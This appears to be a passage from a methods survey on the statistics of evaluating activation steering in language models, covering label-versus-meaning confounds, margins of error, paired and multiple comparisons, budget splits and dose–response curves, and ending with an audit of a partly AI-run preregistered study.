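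The study didn't test personality traits, but it found that two professional viewpoints, economic and legal, shared a large component that was also close to the ethical one (a cosine of about 0.7). Directions for personas and experts may overlap in the same way. Some of the failures on the 512 concepts fit this pattern, such as the behavioural economist who came out as a psychologist. But with the best extraction, over 90% of the answers about fears, places and experts passed on Llama 3.1 8B, and a direction that carried only a request to fear something could hardly have produced the right fear so often. The amount of overlap between rival directions evidently varies with the kind of concept. Their cosine is a quick first check, and scoring every answer for the rival concept as well shows whether the overlap matters.

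### The meaning of an answer or its letter

If the wanted answer was always C in multiple-choice training examples, the direction may carry the meaning of that answer or just a preference for the letter C. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* by keeping the direction fixed and reassigning the letters.

They used NormBank, a collection of social situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. Cooking on a boat, for example, is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef. During extraction, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then steered four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on new questions, using all six ways of assigning the letters to the meanings. The next table shows how much steering raised the log probability of the target relative to its opposite, first with the target defined by the letters'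 meanings during extraction, then by their meanings in the current question. The effect of random directions has been subtracted from both figures.

| A, B and C now mean | Shift by old letter | Shift by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (as in training) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
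| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

When the letters change, the preference for the old letter persists, while the shift towards the meaning shrinks, disappears or turns negative. In the original format, steering looks clearly successful, and subtracting random directions does not reveal this problem.

A larger test also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers. The model continued to favour the label in the same place in the alphabet or number series (C, Z or 3), wherever it stood on the page. Here are the results for each model, with 95% confidence intervals:

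| Model | Shift by old label | Shift by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 (0.56 to 0.56) | 0.08 (0.07 to 0.08) |
| Mistral 7B | 2.02 (2.01 to 2.03) | 0.35 (0.34 to 0.36) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.35 (1.35 to 1.36) | 0.53 (0.52 to 0.55) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.55 (1.53 to 1.56) | 2.20 (2.16 to 2.24) |

Many questions share a setting and a behaviour, so they aren't independent. Gao and colleagues use clustering to account for this. They draw whole groups of related questions at random, recalculate the result and repeat this thousands of times. The intervals are still very narrow, but they reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The results favour the meaning in Qwen and the label in the other three models, and adding more questions wouldn't show how common either pattern is among models in general.

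The result also depended on the task. On a test of logical inference, steering followed the label more than the meaning overall, again with Qwen as the exception. On a set of actions described as bad, ok or good, steering followed the meaning more under all five reassignments. The researchers steered three of the four models at layers near the middle for that set, but about three quarters of the way through for NormBank. When they steered halfway through on NormBank, the effect followed the meaning slightly more there too, so the layer may explain some of the difference between the tasks.

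One remedy is to extract the direction before the model has seen the options. When Gao and colleagues tried this, the preference for the old letter almost vanished, but so did most of the small shift towards the meaning, so very little steering remained. Another option is to vary the letters during extraction, but Tan and colleagues did this and still found that some behaviours were easier to steer when the matching answer had a particular letter.

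This confusion can distort results from two-choice questions, including those for the original directions of Panickssery and colleagues, but free-text tests such as AxBench avoid it. When Gao and colleagues applied these directions to two Llama 2 models, the refusal direction greatly raised the score for the matching letter but didn't make the models refuse more in free text. The sycophancy direction lowered the multiple-choice score but made the written answers more sycophantic.

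## Sample size, uncertainty and multiple tests

A success rate measured on a list of concepts estimates the rate on similar concepts outside the list. Its precision depends much more on the number of concepts than on the number of generated texts.

### What counts as one observation

The unit of analysis is whatever a researcher wants to generalise over. For the claim that a method steers 60% of concepts, the unit is the concept, so a thousand outputs from ten concepts give a sample size of ten.

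If C independent concepts pass at a rate p, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / C)

At a rate of 50%, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points with 512 concepts, 9.8 with 100 and 13.9 with 50. Halving the margin takes four times as many concepts. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For 99 passes out of 100, it gives an upper limit above 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard replacement, runs from about 94.6% to 99.8% in that case.

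Counting outputs instead of concepts can make a result look far more precise than it is. Suppose the true rates of individual concepts have a standard deviation of 0.3, and single outputs vary around their concept's rate with a standard deviation of 0.4. With 100 outputs for each of ten concepts, the standard error of the overall rate is

√(0.3²/10 + 0.4²/1000) = 0.096

Someone who counted 1,000 independent outputs would get √(0.25/1000) = 0.016, a sixth of the correct figure.

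The margin formula also assumes independent concepts, and near-duplicates are not independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the same problem for ordinary benchmarks, where several questions may concern one passage of text. The remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds the products of deviations within each cluster:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (ordinary) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

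The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster, and s̄ is the overall mean. If a model tends to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one. Near-duplicate labels in a concept list have the same effect. If 500 labels were 250 pairs of duplicates, the margin of error at a rate of 50% would be 6.2 points instead of 4.4.

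### Too few shared questions

Most steering tests put the same questions to many concepts, and some questions make any concept easier to express. One can write the score of concept c on question q as

score = μ + a + b + e

where μ is the overall mean, a is how far the concept lies above or below it, b is the same for the question, and e is everything else, including the chance variation between answers. Averaging over C concepts and Q questions averages C values of a, Q values of b and CQ values of e. If all these values are independent, their variances add:

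variance of the mean = σ²(concepts)/C + σ²(questions)/Q + σ²(residual)/(CQ)

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 between concepts, 0.1 between questions and 0.4 for the residual. With 100 concepts and 5 questions, the variance of the mean is 0.0009 + 0.0020 + 0.00032 = 0.00322, so the standard error is 0.057. Leaving out the question term would give 0.035. The five questions contribute more than half of the variance, although questions differ much less than concepts do.

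Adding concepts doesn't reduce the question term:

| Concepts | Shared questions | Outputs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.057 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.046 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 0.034 |

Even with infinitely many concepts, five questions would leave a standard error of 0.045.

The 512-concept benchmark has this weakness because Davarmanesh and colleagues use only 25 questions, five for each class, and all concepts in a class share the same five. Under the assumed standard deviations, the margin would be about 11 points for one class and 5 points for the average of all five classes. Two classes would have to differ by about 16 points before the choice of questions and concepts became unlikely to explain the gap. The real margins may be smaller, especially for rates near 100%, where scores vary less. Researchers could calculate them from the pass rate for each question.

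Giving each concept its own questions solves most of the problem without requiring more outputs. The question variance is then divided by CQ, and 500 outputs give a standard error of 0.035 instead of 0.057. A researcher who cares only about five particular questions can leave out the question term, but the result then can't be generalized to other questions.

Psychologists and neuroscientists have long had the same problem with the words and pictures they show participants. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* argues that a small set of shared stimuli limits a brain-imaging study as much as a small number of participants does. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition in reaction-time experiments, for example from 40 participants and 40 stimuli. That number doesn't apply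 to steering because the variances are different, but the reason for sampling both participants and stimuli still applies.

### Comparing two methods on the same concepts

Suppose method A steers 60 of 100 concepts and method B steers 50 of 100. If the two methods were tested on different sets of concepts, the standard error of the 10-point difference would be 7 points. The 95% interval would run from −4 to 24 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

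If both methods used the same concepts, one can pair the results:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 45 | 15 |
| A fails | 5 | 35 |

Only the 20 concepts on which the methods give different results contribute to the measured difference between them. Scoring each concept as A's result minus B's gives 1 for 15 concepts, −1 for 5 and 0 for the rest. These scores have a mean of 0.10 and a variance of 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19, so the standard error is √(0.19/100), or 4.4 points. The interval now runs from about 1.5 to 18.5 and excludes zero. Pairing narrows the interval without adding data because it removes the variation between easy and hard concepts. Readers need the result for every concept to make this comparison, because class averages don't show where the two methods differ.

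Pairing the methods on the same questions also removes much of the variation between questions. Using only five shared questions therefore adds less uncertainty to a comparison of methods than to an estimate of an absolute rate. Some uncertainty remains because a question may suit one method better than the other.

The number of concepts needed to find a difference δ follows from a formula that Miller gives for benchmark questions. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, it becomes

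C = 7.85 × (variance of the differences) / δ²

With a variance of 0.19, it takes about 150 concepts to detect a 10-point difference and about 600 to detect a 5-point difference. With 500 concepts, the smallest difference one can reliably detect is about 5.5 points.

Averaging repeated answers to each question can make a paired comparison more sensitive. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated the noise due to the choice of questions from the noise due to a model answering the same question differently each time. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that an unpaired comparison of two typical models can establish is 11 points. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with many averaged answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Once pairing has removed the differences in difficulty between questions, most of the remaining noise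 usually comes from variation in the answers.

Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose probable tokens more often, is a poor substitute for averaging repeated answers. In an example by Miller, a model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, each probability becomes 0 or 1. Repeated answers to a question no longer vary, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and more repeats cannot reduce it.

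### When a test finds no difference

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equal. Suppose method A leads method B by 4 percentage points on 50 concepts, and the methods disagree on a fifth of the concepts. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −8 to 16 points, so the data are compatible with a clear lead for either method.

To claim that two methods perform equally well, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference they will ignore. If they choose 5 percentage points, they can call the methods equivalent at the usual 5% level when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and 5. If the methods give different results on a fifth of the concepts, this takes about 220 concepts, even when the measured difference is zero.

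*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such bounds to test whether a model's dispositions have changed. It also includes a null test that compares two samples of answers from the same model, so any difference it finds is a false alarm. The equivalent for steering is to run the same directions twice and compare the runs as if they were two methods. This would have helped interpret the drops of a few points between two runs on the 512 concepts.

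### Intervals by resampling

The resampling that Gao and colleagues used in the answer-letter study is a form of the bootstrap, which gives an interval without a formula for the standard error. The program draws with replacement, so some items appear twice in a sample and others not at all. For a concept benchmark, it should draw whole concepts instead of single outputs:

1. Draw C concepts from the list with replacement, keeping all outputs for each one under both methods.
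2. If the concepts share questions, draw Q questions in the same way and keep only the outputs that match.
3. Calculate the difference between the methods on this sample.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the list contains near-duplicates, step 1 should draw whole groups of similar concepts, as Gao and colleagues did with related questions. *A Calibrated Instrument* likewise resamples whole questions because paraphrases of the same question are not independent.

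The bootstrap can't make up for a small number of questions. Five questions allow only 126 different bootstrap samples, and the resulting interval tends to be too narrow. With so few questions, printing the rate for each one is more informative, because readers can see whether a single question is causing a difference.

### Many methods and many concepts

At a 5% significance level, about one test in twenty gives a false positive when there is no real difference, and large evaluations involve far more than twenty tests. The five extraction algorithms tested on the 512 concepts form ten pairs, which makes fifty comparisons across the five classes. Even if all the algorithms were equally good, two or three of these comparisons would be expected to show a significant difference by chance.

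*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models on the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs without correcting for multiple tests produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations. This is lower than the 26% expected from six independent tests because the pairs share models, so their errors tend to occur together.

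Holm's method keeps the chance of making any false claims at or below 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, the average share of claims that are false. With m tests, it finds the largest p-value that is at most its rank in the sorted list times 0.05/m, and accepts that result and all those before it.

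Suppose five comparisons have these p-values:

| p-value | Holm's limit | Significant by Holm? | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Significant by Benjamini–Hochberg? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0100 | yes | 0.01 | yes |
| 0.011 | 0.0125 | yes | 0.02 | yes |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | no | 0.03 | yes |
| 0.045 | 0.0250 | no | 0.04 | no |
| 0.300 | 0.0500 | no | 0.05 | no |

Without a correction, four comparisons would count as significant. Holm's method keeps two and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps three. Holm's method suits a short list of claims that each matter, such as which method is best. Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, which suits a search through hundreds of concepts where a few false positives are tolerable. Ong and colleagues used this kind of correction for their thousands of behaviour pairs.

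The choice of correction for multiple tests determines how many random directions a study needs as controls. If a researcher tests 500 concept directions, about 25 would pass at the 5% level even if none had any effect. Under Holm's method, the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.0001, which requires 9,999 random directions. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, 39 random directions are enough if 250 of the concept directions beat every control. If only five do, the study needs 1,999.

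Correcting for multiple tests also changes published comparisons. Mandujano Reyes compared six language models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three after it. A second defensible analysis confirmed only two of those three. The third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the limit of 0.0033, so a ranking that depends on that difference isn't secure.

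His second analysis, a mixed-effects model, estimates the variation between questions directly. His first version of the model allowed for differences between academic subjects but not between individual questions, and so lost the benefit of pairing. Adding the questions reduced the standard error of a difference from 0.0157 to 0.0130. An analysis of steering would have the same problem if it included the class of each concept but not the concept itself. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, applies either correction method to every pair of models, so users can't correct only the comparisons they wish to report.

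### How to split a budget

The number of outputs that a study generates is

outputs = concepts × questions × strengths × repeats

For a single strength without repeats, the variance formula shows the best split. The standard error is smallest when

concepts / questions = σ²(concepts) / σ²(questions)

With standard deviations of 0.3 across concepts and 0.1 across questions, the best ratio is nine concepts for each shared question. For 500 outputs, that means about 67 concepts and 7 or 8 questions, which would give a standard error of 0.055. This is hardly better than the 0.057 from 100 concepts and 5 questions. The exact ratio therefore matters little unless it is extreme, as with 500 concepts and a single question, which would give a standard error of 0.10.

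Testing several strengths uses up the budget much faster. The next table compares three ways to spend 10,000 outputs, with the same standard deviations:

| Plan | Concepts in the test | Test questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight strengths for every concept and question | 250 | 5 | 0.050 |
| Best of eight strengths for each concept, chosen on five other questions | 200 | 10 | 0.039 |
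| One strength for all, chosen in a pilot with 50 concepts, five questions and eight strengths | 400 | 20 | 0.027 |

The first plan provides a curve for every concept. The second measures what a user would get after tuning each direction, which is usually the more relevant figure. The third is the most precise, but it underestimates a method if different concepts need different strengths. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* takes an approach similar to the first plan and studies how the effect changes with strength on only 12 concepts. This is reasonable for studying curves, but a success rate from 12 concepts would have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points.

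When estimating a rate, it is usually better to add new questions or concepts than to repeat the same question. A repeat reduces only the chance variation between answers, while a new question or concept also reduces other sources of variation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested this on MMLU, where each model's accuracy on the full set of questions was known. With the same number of calls, asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as asking more questions and, once those ran out, varying the wording of the prompt. Wang's result is consistent with this because Wang compared two models on the same questions, while Messing estimated the accuracy of one model at a time, so differences between questions contributed fully to the error.

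Part of the budget should also go to additional judges. If a study's only judge is too lenient, adding concepts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the bias. Messing adds the variance between judges, divided by the number of judges, to the variance formula. If strictness varies between judges with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the third plan rises from 2.7 points to 5.7 with one judge and to 4.0 with three.

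In Messing's data on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall rating, and their disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judge's prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts cut the standard error by 49% but took nine times as many judge calls. Using the same judges with five prompts and eight repeats cut the standard error by only 5% more and took 120 times as many calls.

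Ignoring this error does more harm as the sample grows. Messing had three judges score answers to thousands of requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt were reasonably accurate with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, the nominal 95% intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around one judge's scores. A small pilot that crosses several judges, prompts and concepts can show which source of error is largest before the main study.

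Some measurements take too much compute to run on the full list of concepts. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* runs its more demanding measures on 50 concepts, which gives a margin of error of 13.9 percentage points at a rate of 50%. It tests full fine-tuning on 20 concepts, which raises the margin to 21.9 points. It tests the other methods on the same 50 concepts, which allows paired comparisons and recovers some of the lost precision.

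### Curves instead of single strengths

A success rate at one strength leaves open whether a method is weak or has merely received too small a dose. Pharmacologists distinguish the potency of a drug, which depends on the dose needed for a given effect, from its maximum effect. For both, they fit a dose–response curve. One common form has four parameters:

effect = r₀ + (r₁ − r₀) / (1 + (m/α)ᵏ)

Here α is the steering strength (the dose), r₀ and r₁ are the levels at the two ends of the curve, k is its steepness, and m is the midpoint, the strength that produces half of the full change.

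The ratio of two effects at a single strength can't separate potency from maximum effect. Suppose that in ordinary chat a direction has a maximum effect of 80 points and a midpoint of 10, with r₀ = 0 and k = 1. At strength 10 the effect is 40 points. When the same model works as an agent, the effect at strength 10 is only 20 points, a ratio of 0.5. Two quite different curves fit this result:

| | Maximum | Midpoint | Effect at 10 | Effect at 90 | Ratio to chat at 90 |
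|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80 | 10 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 72 | – |
| Agent, weaker maximum | 40 | 10 | 20 | 36 | 0.50 |
| Agent, lower potency | 80 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 0.83 |

A user can make up for most of a loss in potency by increasing the steering strength, but no increase will restore the effect if the maximum is lower.

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured how refusal changed with steering strength in six open-weight models, both in chat and in a scaffold that let the model call dummy tools over several turns. Some directions made a model refuse and others stopped it from refusing. Pinto examined the ratio between the agent and chat effects in five cases. In each case, the agent effect was larger than the chat effect at some strengths and smaller at others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11.

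Two models with similar ratios also changed in opposite directions. Llama's midpoint rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in the agent, while Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 33.0 to 20.6, so a setting chosen in chat would be slightly too weak for the Llama agent and much too strong for the Qwen one. The ratios, each measured at one strength, were 1.00 for Llama and 1.04 for Qwen, which made steering seem to transfer unchanged in both.

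Steering strengths have no common unit across models, so shifts can be compared only as proportions. From chat to agent use, the midpoint fell by 886 for Gemma 3 12B and by 12.4 for Qwen, but both agents needed about 62% of the strength that worked in chat.

The strengths tested have to cover the part of the curve where the effect changes. Pinto required at least five strengths in each setting, with the highest at least four times the lowest and the curve's midpoint between them. Only one of 25 earlier pairs of curves met this rule. Strengths that are too high can also distort the estimate. In OLMo 2 7B, the agent's score for coherent refusals reached 0.995 at strength 30 and fell to about zero at 43, because the text had collapsed. The fitted curve put the midpoint in this collapse and gave a shift of +20.4, while the point where the measured scores first crossed one half gave −3.6. Pinto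 excluded the case, although it would have been the largest upward shift in the study.

There is limited evidence that midpoints can move in both directions. Five of the eight curves Pinto fitted in each setting showed a clear shift in an accepted case, but two of those five came from the same Qwen model, so the five represent only four models. Only Llama's midpoint shifted upwards, and the interval for that shift included zero when Pinto left out the highest strengths. There is stronger evidence that a single ratio can mislead, because the ratio changed with strength in most cases, whatever the direction of the shift.

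### A registered check that only half ran

Preregistering a study means writing down its predictions and rules before seeing the data, which prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the best result. Pinto preregistered most parts of the study and published the failures. For example, Pinto registered a prediction that Gemma's midpoint would rise in the agent, but it fell, and Pinto reported the predictor as refuted.

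The appendix also lists four errors in the record of controls. One concerns a rule for admitting a case to the study, which required steering to change the refusal rate in chat by at least 25 points and to beat random directions of the same length. The program checked only the first condition. When Pinto later applied the second, it removed one case, which was not among those with a clear shift in the midpoint. The study did use the random directions at a later stage, but in a different test.

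Another error was that a score described as "length-controlled" still correlated with answer length. Pinto had also used random directions as a check but had not subtracted their effect from the curves. Subtracting it left the conclusion unchanged in five of the eight cases. Finally, the program dropped incoherent answers before fitting, so some answers in one setting no longer had a matching answer in the other. At one strength in an accepted case, only eight of 200 pairs remained.

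A registration doesn't show that the registered analysis took place, so the code needs checking too. This is especially important here because an autonomous AI research system wrote the registrations, built the tests and ran the experiments, while Pinto set the direction and reviewed the work. Pinto searched the code for every outcome that the registrations allowed. For two rules in a completed study, the code could not report any of the registered outcomes, so the predictions could neither succeed nor fail. Pinto then wrote the missing code and both predictions held, but the data were known by then.
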